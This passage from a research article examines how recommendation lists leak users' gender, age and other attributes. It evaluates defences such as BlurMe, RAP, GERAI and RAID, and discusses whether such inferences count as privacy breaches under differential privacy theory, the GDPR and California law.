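| none | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
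| 10% | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Slokom and colleagues aim for an AUC of 0.5, the level of random guessing, because a much lower AUC also gives information away. An AUC of 0.14 means that the classifier is reliably wrong, so an attacker who reverses its guesses gets 0.86, almost the same as without any protection.

But even a score of 0.5 shows only that this classifier fails. It was trained on the original histories, because the researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know that the histories have been altered. An attacker who has PerBlur-altered histories from users whose gender is known could train a new classifier on them, and it might learn to recognise men despite the changes.

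With 5 per cent added, BlurMe lowered recommendation quality (nDCG) from 0.163 to 0.154, while with the better version of PerBlur it was 0.164. PerBlur also hid gender less well at that setting, so the comparison overstates its advantage. As in the romance example, women lost more quality than men. Under BlurMe, nDCG fell by 0.014 for women and 0.008 for men. Under PerBlur, it fell by 0.004 for women and rose by 0.002 for men.

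Neither method's published tests include an attack on recommendation lists. If the disguised history contained no information about gender, a list computed only from that history wouldn't contain any either. But if all we know is that one classifier can't infer gender from the history, the history may still contain information about gender, and so may the list.

### Training against an attacker

Beigi and colleagues built the protection into the recommender. Their system, RAP, trains a recommender and an attacker against each other, which amounts to solving

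min over R, max over P of (L(R) − α L(P)).

L(R) is the recommender's ranking error, L(P) is the attacker's error in guessing gender, age and occupation, and α sets the weight given to privacy. The attacker P is trained to lower L(P), which makes the whole expression larger. The recommender R is trained to lower L(R) and raise L(P). In each round, the program adjusts the recommender on a batch of 32 users, produces their lists, and then trains the attacker on those users' histories, lists and embeddings.

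The separate attacker used for testing has part of the target's history as well as the list. RAP lowered this attacker's AUC for gender from 0.766 to 0.604 when the list had 35 films, 0.571 with 40 and 0.528 with 45. Recommendation precision fell only slightly, from 0.156 to 0.152 with 35 films.

These results are too good to take at face value, because the attacker did worse than it would have by ignoring the data and guessing from the class shares alone. Such guessing gets a micro-averaged AUC of 0.71 for gender, and RAP's scores are all well below that. RAP scored 0.73 for occupation, where guessing gets 0.75, and 0.53 to 0.54 for age, where guessing gets at least 0.63.

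This is probably because the attacker had trained only on untouched histories and was then given a mixture of history and RAP's recommendations. An attacker who trained on that mixture could always fall back on the class shares, so the AUC for gender should not drop much below 0.71. The experiment shows that RAP can mislead an attacker who hasn't prepared for it, but doesn't measure how much information is left for one who has.

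RAP protects only the attributes it is trained to hide. A version trained only to hide gender lowered the AUC for gender to 0.533 but left age at 0.679, close to the 0.705 without protection. The balance between privacy and recommendation quality is also hard to control. As α rose, the attack got weaker up to α = 0.5 and then stronger again, while the recommendations got worse throughout.

Beigi and colleagues also report that RAP beats BlurMe, whose precision in their test was only 0.118. Slokom and colleagues say the evidence for this is weak because BlurMe did much better in their own experiments and in the original BlurMe experiments. One possible reason is that Beigi and colleagues combined BlurMe with matrix factorisation but compared it with a neural recommender, so some of the difference may be unrelated to privacy.

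### Noise in the recommender's inputs and training

Zhang and colleagues criticised RAP because it is designed for one type of attacker. Their alternative, GERAI, is a graph neural network with random noise added to both the user data and the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The data includes about twenty facts about each user, such as gender, age group, occupation and rating statistics. Before the recommender receives them, a program picks eight at random for each user, adds noise to those and blanks out the rest. To add noise to the loss, GERAI replaces the usual ranking loss with a simpler polynomial and adds random numbers to its coefficients.

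The table extends the earlier comparison of BPR and GCN on MovieLens 100K, in which the attacker has both the target's history and recommendation list. The attack scores are averages over the six list lengths. The last column shows how often a film the researchers had held back appeared among the first ten recommendations.

| Recommender | Gender | Age | Occupation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
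| BPR, unprotected | 0.792 | 0.696 | 0.273 | 0.507 |
| GCN, unprotected | 0.865 | 0.726 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| BlurMe | 0.779 | 0.706 | 0.266 | 0.263 |
| Differentially private matrix factorisation | 0.770 | 0.697 | 0.267 | 0.280 |
| RAP | 0.772 | 0.667 | 0.259 | 0.475 |
| GERAI | 0.756 | 0.657 | 0.255 | 0.495 |

GERAI has the lowest attack scores and loses little quality. But compared with BPR, which never receives anyone's gender, it lowers the score of the attack on gender by less than 4 points, or about seven people in a test group of 189. RAP, which seemed strong in its own test, lowers it by 2 points. No defence that changes only the list could do much here, because the attacker also always has the full history.

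The comparison with GCN is more informative. Both systems use personal attributes, and the attacker has the same histories with both, so apart from chance, the drop in score from 0.865 to 0.756 must come from the lists. With lists of five films, either kind of noise alone reduced the score from 0.851 to about 0.79, and both together reduced it to 0.760. GERAI therefore seems to undo a leak that is mostly absent from BPR but present in GCN. It may be worthwhile for a service that wants to use its customers' gender, but a service that doesn't use it gains much less.

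### Making the groups' embeddings overlap

*RAID* presents a defence that works on the embeddings and needs no built-in attacker. A classifier can tell men from women if their embeddings form different clouds of points. RAID moves both clouds onto a common one during the recommender's training.

It measures the distance between two clouds by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the least total effort needed to move the points of one onto the other. The common cloud P* is the one that minimises

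λ₁W²(P₁, P) + λ₂W²(P₂, P) − τH(P),

where P₁ and P₂ are the two groups' clouds, W is the distance between clouds, and the weights λ reflect the sizes of the groups. H measures how spread out the common cloud is, and the term with τ keeps it from shrinking to a point, which would erase everyone's taste along with their gender. Training starts with the recommendations alone. Later it adds a penalty for each group's distance from P*, and recalculates P* at intervals.

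Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with women at 1 and 2 and men at 5 and 6. If women have a weight of 0.28 and men 0.72, and τ is zero, the common cloud is at 3.88 and 4.88. The men move by 1.12 and the women by 2.88. The method deliberately moves the larger group less to keep average quality high, so the smaller group's recommendations change more.

On MovieLens 1M, an attacker with the unprotected embeddings from three recommenders could infer users' gender with a macro recall of 0.70 to 0.75. With RAID, macro recall was 0.50 for all three, the same as guessing. The share of users whose test film appeared in the top ten fell from 0.100–0.106 to 0.085–0.098. Averaged over all four datasets, RAID reduced recommendation quality by about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for adversarial training like RAP's and almost 60 per cent for adding noise to the finished embeddings.

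This attacker is better prepared than the one used against RAP, because it learned from labelled users' protected embeddings. On MovieLens, other classifiers did only slightly better at most, with the best reaching a macro recall of 0.53. The protection was weaker on a large Last.fm dataset, where recall for gender with one recommender fell only from 0.73 to 0.64.

*RAID* does not test attacks on recommendation lists. But its results are encouraging for lists too, because a list computed from embeddings that reveal nothing about gender can reveal gender only through the films it leaves out.

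### What happened to the lists of a fairness-trained recommender

Zhang and Liu attacked the lists of a protected recommender, FairMI, a fairness system designed to remove information about gender from the embeddings and keep the rest. The table shows how accurately their attacks inferred gender in MovieLens 1M, where always guessing "man" is right for about 71.7 per cent of users.

| Attacker's knowledge | Ordinary recommender | FairMI |
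|---|---|---|
| List alone | 0.710 | 0.573 |
| List and recommender's embeddings | 0.738 | 0.638 |
| List and item titles | 0.739 | 0.721 |
| List, titles and other users' histories | 0.764 | 0.739 |

FairMI appears to have removed most of the third attacker's advantage over the constant guess and about half of the fourth's. The third attacker, which used item titles, fell from 2.2 points above the constant guess to 0.4. The fourth, which also used other users' histories, fell from 4.7 points above it to 2.2. Zhang and Liu conclude instead that FairMI resists simple attacks but not theirs, which loses only 2 to 3 points. With roughly 600 test users, none of these differences is certain.

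The fall from 0.710 to 0.573 for the list alone is harder to interpret. A classifier that finds nothing useful in the lists should predict "man" for nearly everyone and be right 72 per cent of the time. The classifier that scored 0.573 did worse even than random guessing in proportion to the class shares, which gets 0.59. It may have overfitted, or it may have been trained on the ordinary recommender's lists. The 14-point drop therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much less FairMI's lists reveal. Zhang and Liu also don't report how good FairMI's recommendations were.

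### Swapping films on the finished list

List sanitisation changes a recommender's output without changing the recommender, so it works with any system. Hayder tested the simplest version, which keeps the first few recommendations and fills the rest of the list with random films. The attacker has only the list. Quality is the sum of the recommender's scores for the films on the new list, divided by the sum for the original list.

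| Real and random films | Yahoo Movies, attack | Yahoo Movies, quality | MovieLens 100K, attack | MovieLens 100K, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 real | 0.70 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 3 real, 2 random | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 2 real, 3 random | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 1 real, 4 random | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 5 random | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The quality scores overstate how good the lists are. A completely random list still scores 0.51 on MovieLens, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that the list has kept 81 per cent of its value. A list of three good films and two worthless ones would score about the same.

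On Yahoo Movies, the attack scored 18 points higher on real lists of five films than on random ones. Replacing two of the five with random films removed only 3 of those points, and half of the advantage remained with a single real film. In lists of ten, replacing seven films lowered accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.66. The recommended films reveal much of the same information about the user, so the service has to replace most of the list to reduce the leak much. On MovieLens, replacing seven of ten films lowered accuracy more, from 0.71 to 0.57, but each test group had fewer than 100 people.

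An attacker who knows the method could do even better by ignoring the end of the list, because Hayder's algorithm always puts the random films after the real ones. The user would then be no better protected than if the list contained only the three real films. Shuffling the list would prevent this, but random films would often still stand out, because most films in a catalogue are obscure and most recommendations are not. Hayder suggests using popular films as replacements, or the exponential mechanism, which picks items at random but favours those with high scores.

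Zhang and Liu tried gentler swaps, replacing some films with others in the same category. This barely affected the attack. Accuracy on MovieLens 1M fell from 0.752 to 0.749 for gender, a difference of about two people, and from 0.371 to 0.369 for age. The attacker had item titles and some other users' histories, but even a simpler attack would probably still work after such swaps. If an attacker guesses that a user is a man because *Speed* is an action film, replacing it with *Con Air* would support the same guess.

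Replacing recommended items at random removes the gender signal but also loses the user's taste, while replacing them with items from the same category preserves both. A more promising approach would be to replace a film watched mostly by men with one the user would also enjoy but that is as popular with women as with men. PerBlur does something similar with users' histories, and a service could do the same with finished recommendation lists.

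### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy seems made for this problem, because it comes with a proof. A procedure f is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[f(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ O].

With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.11, so any output of the procedure is about as likely without Anna's record as with it. Differential privacy hides whether Anna took part and what her record contained. It doesn't hide, and isn't meant to hide, the facts about people in general that an attribute inference attack uses, such as that women watch more romances.

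The guarantee also can't sensibly cover Anna's own list. Suppose *Speed* appears on her list with a probability of 60 per cent. With ε = 0.1, it would have to appear with a probability of at least 54 per cent even if her history contained only romances, so the list would hardly be personal. For *Speed* to appear on 60 per cent of action fans' lists and only 1 per cent of romance fans' lists, ε must be at least 4.1, and then a single film can change an attacker's odds by a factor of 60.

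Joint differential privacy deals with this conflict by leaving Anna's list out of the guarantee. It requires that the lists of all the other users, taken together, hardly depend on her record. This would protect her against the attack by Calandrino and colleagues, in which fake accounts receive her purchases as recommendations, but not against somebody who sees the list on her screen.

Users can protect their own lists by adding noise to their whole history before it leaves their device, a method called local differential privacy. Anything the recommender computes from the noisy history alone has the same privacy guarantee. But when Beigi and colleagues tried a method that adds noise to the ratings in this way, precision fell by more than half, from 0.156 to 0.071, and the AUC for inferring gender was still 0.659.

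GERAI adds local differential privacy noise only to its twenty or so facts about each user. The user's films go into the recommender without this noise, and GERAI builds the user's embedding from them. The privacy budget for the facts is ε = 20, so the guarantee allows a noisy record to be up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely for one person as for another, which is no practical protection.

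The noise on gender alone is stronger than this suggests. GERAI divides its budget among the eight facts that it keeps, which leaves 2.5 for each, so a noisy record can multiply the odds of a given gender by at most e^2.5, or about 12. If 28 per cent of users are women, a noisy record of "woman" raises the odds that the user is a woman from 0.39 to at most 4.7, a probability of 83 per cent. GERAI also blanks out gender completely for more than half of the users. These steps give real protection to the gender field, but not to the films.

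The budget for the noise in training is only 0.4, which corresponds to a factor of 1.5. But that guarantee covers a single training example, which consists of a user, a film they rated and a film they didn't. Someone with 100 rated films contributes at least 100 examples, and the guarantee for all of them together has an exponent of at least 40, which is again far too large to be meaningful. Any evidence that GERAI protects a person's list therefore has to come from experiments, not from the proofs.

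### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker can train a classifier on labelled lists collected from a protected service. Those lists already include the defence's changes, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works. Testing a defence against an attacker who trained on unprotected lists therefore means testing it against an unusually weak attacker. The table shows what data the attackers in these experiments had.

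| Defence | Data about the target | Attacker's training data |
|---|---|---|
| BlurMe and PerBlur | changed history | original histories |
| RAP | part of the history, and list | original histories |
| GERAI | history and list | apparently histories and protected lists |
| RAID | embedding | protected embeddings |
| FairMI | list, with and without extra knowledge | not stated |
| Random replacement | list | not stated |
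| Same-category swaps | list, titles and other users' histories | not stated |

Only the tests of FairMI and random replacement include an attacker who has just the target's list, and neither Zhang and Liu nor Hayder says whether that attacker trained on protected lists. RAID was tested against the best-prepared attackers, who tried about a dozen kinds of classifier on its embeddings. However, the attacks that *RAID* calls adaptive change only the classifier or the number of labelled users and are not tailored to the defence.

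The missing test would be fairly easy to run. Someone could produce lists for the MovieLens 1M users with RAID or FairMI, train the simple classifiers from Slokom's thesis or from Edizel and colleagues on the new lists, and then compare the classifiers' macro recall with 0.50 and the quality of the new lists with that of the originals. Reporting list quality separately for men and women would also be useful, since the smaller group's lists are likely to lose the most quality.

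## Whether a correct guess is a privacy breach

Slokom and colleagues conclude that user information surviving from the training data into the lists "constitutes a privacy leak". Their abstract is more cautious and calls it a weak signal that researchers could study further as a leak. Their experiments, like the others, measure how often a classifier guesses right. To get from there to a breach of privacy takes an argument, which for a user called Anna goes like this:

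1. Anna's list depends on her private history.
2. From the list, an observer learns an attribute that Anna has withheld.
3. Learning it in this way violates a reasonable expectation of hers.
4. So the list leaks private information about Anna.

### Where the list comes from

With most recommenders, Anna's list depends on her history, since a different history would have given her different films. If the recommender lists bestsellers, her history affects only which ones are left out.

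Suppose a service shows the same list to everybody in a postcode. Anna gets this list even if she has never watched anything, yet a stranger who recognises it learns where she lives. If 60 per cent of the people there are over 65, compared with 20 per cent nationally, the stranger can also make a better guess at her age. The list discloses her postcode, which the service got from her own data, but the guess about her age comes from public census figures, and a neighbour who knows her address could make it without the list.

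The argument should therefore start from the broader claim that the list depends on something private about Anna. This may be her history, her address or the gender she registered with.

### What the observer learns

Wu and colleagues define attribute inference as an attack on information that users do not want to disclose. The people in the MovieLens experiments had all disclosed the attributes being guessed, so the experiments test whether a guess can be correct, but not whether it exposes something a person wanted to hide. Anna's flatmate, for example, already knows her gender, so he or she learns nothing from the list.

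A correct guess doesn't prove that the observer learned anything either. In the earlier example, the attacker who sorted users by the romance films on their lists labelled 445 men correctly, but could have done so without the lists by labelling every user a man. The lists only raised the probability that each was a man from 72 to 89 per cent. For the 225 women whom the attacker identified, the correct guess depended entirely on the list. How much Anna's list gives away depends on how much it changes the odds, whether or not the final guess is right.

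### What Anna can expect

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Anna expects the film service to know what she watches, and she expects a visitor to see what is on her television. She doesn't expect a coupon finder in her browser to copy every list she gets and sell an estimate of her age. The visitor and the coupon finder might make the same correct guess from the same list, but only the coupon finder violates her expectations.

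In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question in a case about the data Meta collects when Facebook users visit other websites. The court held that people don't make their data public just by visiting a site. They do so only if they have knowingly chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people. At most, visitors can expect the site's operator to see the data and, with their explicit consent, to share it with certain third parties. The ruling interprets one exception in data protection law, but its reasoning also fits recommendation lists, because a person who watches films hasn't published the resulting list.

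The case is harder when Anna posts the screenshot herself. She chose to publish the titles, so she has little reason to complain if a reader sees five romances and guesses that she is a woman. But she may not know that a classifier could use the same titles to estimate her age or occupation. Her expectation of privacy seems stronger for attributes that no human reader would think to infer.

### The smoker in the study

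The most serious objection to the argument comes from the theory behind differential privacy. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth imagine a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer then raises the premiums of a smoker who took part. The study has harmed him, but Dwork and Roth say it did not leak his private information, because its conclusion would have been the same without him.

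An observer who guesses Anna's gender also applies the group-level fact that women get more romances than men do. This fact comes from other people's data and would hold even if Anna had never joined the service. Jayaraman and Evans note that survey researchers have studied how to fill in missing values from such facts since the 1970s, traditionally without treating this imputation as a privacy issue.

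Jayaraman and Evans also tested how much staying out of the data protects people. They picked out about 39 hospital patients whose Hispanic ethnicity an attack could infer by reading a model's inner workings, but not by imputation. They removed these patients' records and retrained the model. The attack still worked on about 23 of them, and on about 11 patients it had missed before. Training with differential privacy didn't help either. Of the 100 patients whom the attack rated most likely to be Hispanic, 49 per cent were Hispanic when the candidates came from the training data, and 48 per cent when they didn't. The model had revealed a pattern in the population that the attack could apply to anybody.

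But Anna's situation differs from the smoker's. The insurer already knew that the man smoked, whereas the observer knew nothing about Anna's taste before seeing her list. If she had never joined the service, there would be no list, and the observer could say only that 28 per cent of the service's users are women. Jayaraman and Evans' attacker also starts with most of the target's record, while the observer has only Anna's list.

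Jayaraman and Evans point out that withholding data can sometimes protect people if the risk comes from their own records, but not if it comes from a pattern in the population. Anna could have prevented the guess by not using the service, so by this test the list does disclose something about her.

Anna's list can reveal something about her gender, even though the step from her taste in films to her gender is ordinary statistics. A defender of the objection could reply that the list itself discloses only her taste, but the same argument would apply to a stranger's receipt for insulin. Concluding from the receipt that the stranger has diabetes also requires the general fact that people with diabetes use insulin, and few people would say that the receipt therefore reveals nothing about the stranger's health. The two cases differ in the strength of the evidence. The receipt makes diabetes almost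 certain, while a few romances only make one gender more likely.

The objection therefore shows that a classifier's success depends on both public or borrowed knowledge about groups and private evidence about one person, and that only the private evidence is a disclosure by the list. It doesn't rule out that a list can leak a person's gender.

However, knowledge about groups isn't always harmless. Jayaraman and Evans argue that releasing a model adds no risk if an attacker could make the same inferences from public data, but does add risk if the pattern was not public. Most people know that romances appeal more to women, but it takes data to learn which of 3,700 films are more common on women's lists. Jayaraman and Evans cite Graham Cormode, who argued that an inference about a population is a privacy risk if it makes guesses about individuals more accurate. In a recommender, the users who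 disclose their gender make it easier to guess Anna's, and she can't prevent this by leaving her own gender field blank.

The word "leak" fits best when the recommender uses the attribute itself. For example, Anna tells the service that she is a woman, the service uses this to choose her films, and an observer infers her gender from the films. If the recommender uses only histories, the service may never have had her gender. Slokom and colleagues' measure of survival is meant to capture this difference.

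They also argue that recommenders should not strengthen the signal about users' personal attributes in a list without good cause. This is in line with data minimisation, the principle that a service should use no more personal data than it needs. The advice is sound even if you doubt that guessing someone's gender is a breach. On MovieLens 1M, for example, using gender brought no benefit that could justify even a small risk.

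### One member of a household

A couple and their 17-year-old son share a streaming account, and one evening it recommends a row of gay romances. The parents have never watched any, so they conclude that their son has and that he is gay.

The conclusion that the son watched such films doesn't depend much on statistics about groups. The parents reach it by ruling themselves out, much as Calandrino and colleagues detected the trace of a single customer's purchase. If the films were recommended because of what the son watched, his own data changed the result, so Dwork and Roth's reason for clearing the medical study doesn't apply.

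The conclusion that he is gay is an inference from what people who watch such films are like, and it may be false, since he may have watched one with a friend. Even the first conclusion could be wrong, because the recommender may have picked the films based on a musical his mother liked.

An attack's average accuracy wouldn't reveal this danger. A classifier that sees only the account can't distinguish which of the three people a film was meant for, and might do no better than guessing. But the parents know who lives in the house, so a single row of films may be enough for them to work out whom it was meant for.

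### Wrong guesses

Most guesses can be wrong when an attribute is rare. For example, a shop might have 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 are pregnant. If it recommends baby products to 60 per cent of the pregnant customers and 3 per cent of the others, perhaps because they bought a present for a friend, the recommendations reach 1,200 pregnant customers and 2,940 others. An observer who assumes that everyone with such a list is pregnant will be wrong about 71 per cent of them.

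Those 2,940 people aren't pregnant, so their lists don't reveal a pregnancy. But an employer who wrongly infers one from a list could still pass the person over for promotion. Correcting the mistake may also force someone to disclose something they wanted to keep private, such as a miscarriage.

The argument about Anna can't cover these cases, since nobody can learn something that is false. The harm comes from what the observer believes and does, so defences that aim to mislead can cause it too. Making a classifier reliably wrong about someone's gender, as BlurMe did, may be acceptable if it hides their gender from an advertiser. But a defence that made other customers look pregnant would protect some people at the expense of others.

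### Inferences as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. A recommendation list stored under Anna's account is therefore personal data, and so is a label such as "probably female" that a company attaches to the account. A general rule that women are recommended more romances is not personal data, because it isn't about any identifiable person.

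The regulation covers automated processing and organised files, but it exempts purely personal or household activities. It therefore doesn't apply to a visitor who glances at Anna's screen and guesses her age, or to the parents who draw conclusions about their son. A company that runs a classifier on recommendation lists is covered and needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest.

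The GDPR sets stricter rules for what it calls special categories of data. Article 9, which the law firm Baker McKenzie quotes in a review of recent cases, lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

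Gender, age, occupation and location are not on this list. According to the regulation's preamble, the special categories need extra protection because using them can create significant risks to people's fundamental rights. The preamble doesn't explain why sex and age are missing, although people suffer discrimination because of both. EU law addresses this discrimination mainly through equal-treatment rules, which restrict what employers and others may do with the information instead of generally banning its use.

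### Data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly

Somebody may be able to infer a health problem from a film title, even though the title is not itself health data. *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a judgment of the CJEU, settled whether the stricter rules for sensitive data can apply when the sensitive fact is only inferred. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, which isn't sensitive in itself.

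The court held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The article covers data "revealing" political opinions, which suggests that indirect evidence counts, but data "concerning" sexual orientation, which suggests that the link must be more direct. The court treated the two alike because the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that reveal something about a person's health, and because a narrow reading would undermine the law's aim of strong protection.

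The case also shows how an ordinary attribute can become sensitive. The gender of Anna's partner is not special-category data on its own, but together with Anna's gender it may reveal her sexual orientation.

In the Meta case, the CJEU added that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong, the company was not looking for it, or it concerns someone other than the user. Both the wrong guesses and guesses about the son who shares his parents' account could therefore fall under Article 9. In a 2024 case that Baker McKenzie summarises, the court similarly found that an online pharmacy order can count as health data even though the customer may have bought the medicine for someone else.

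None of these three cases involved a recommendation list, and it is unclear how strong the evidence has to be. Baker McKenzie concludes that the mere possibility of a deduction is enough, but in the Meta case the court told the national judges to check whether the data "actually allow" such information to be revealed. A partner's name or an order for medicine is usually much stronger evidence than a recommended film. If a film counted whenever it slightly changed the odds, nearly every viewing history would be sensitive, especially since the court also held that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if a company collects the data together and can't separate it. A row of gay romances might well meet the standard, but a single musical probably wouldn't.

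The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special-category data, and Baker McKenzie notes that this ban has no exceptions. A platform therefore can't use sensitive data to target advertisements even with a user's consent, though consent can permit a film service to use such data for its recommendations.

### Changes under negotiation

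In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that under this proposal data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. Some released logs, like the one from *Ekstra Bladet*, replace readers' names with random codes, and a recipient who couldn't identify the readers might have been free to run a classifier on such a log without following the GDPR.

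The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add rules on data in which codes replace names. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), they would also let companies train AI systems on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, and people would have a right to object. Final negotiations can start only after the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. The definition was therefore unchanged in early December 2026.

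### California's different test

California's Consumer Privacy Act, as voters amended it in 2020, defines personal information to include any inference that a business draws from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. A stored guess at Anna's age would count, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see such guesses.

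The act also lists sensitive information, which includes health, religious beliefs and sexual orientation but not gender. Unlike the GDPR's list, the act's list includes precise location, though a guess at someone's state or continent would be too vague to qualify.

In California, consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if the business handles the information to infer characteristics about them. A service that recommends gay romances only because similar viewers enjoyed them could therefore be exempt. It could not claim this exemption in the EU, where the Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled that the company's purpose makes no difference.
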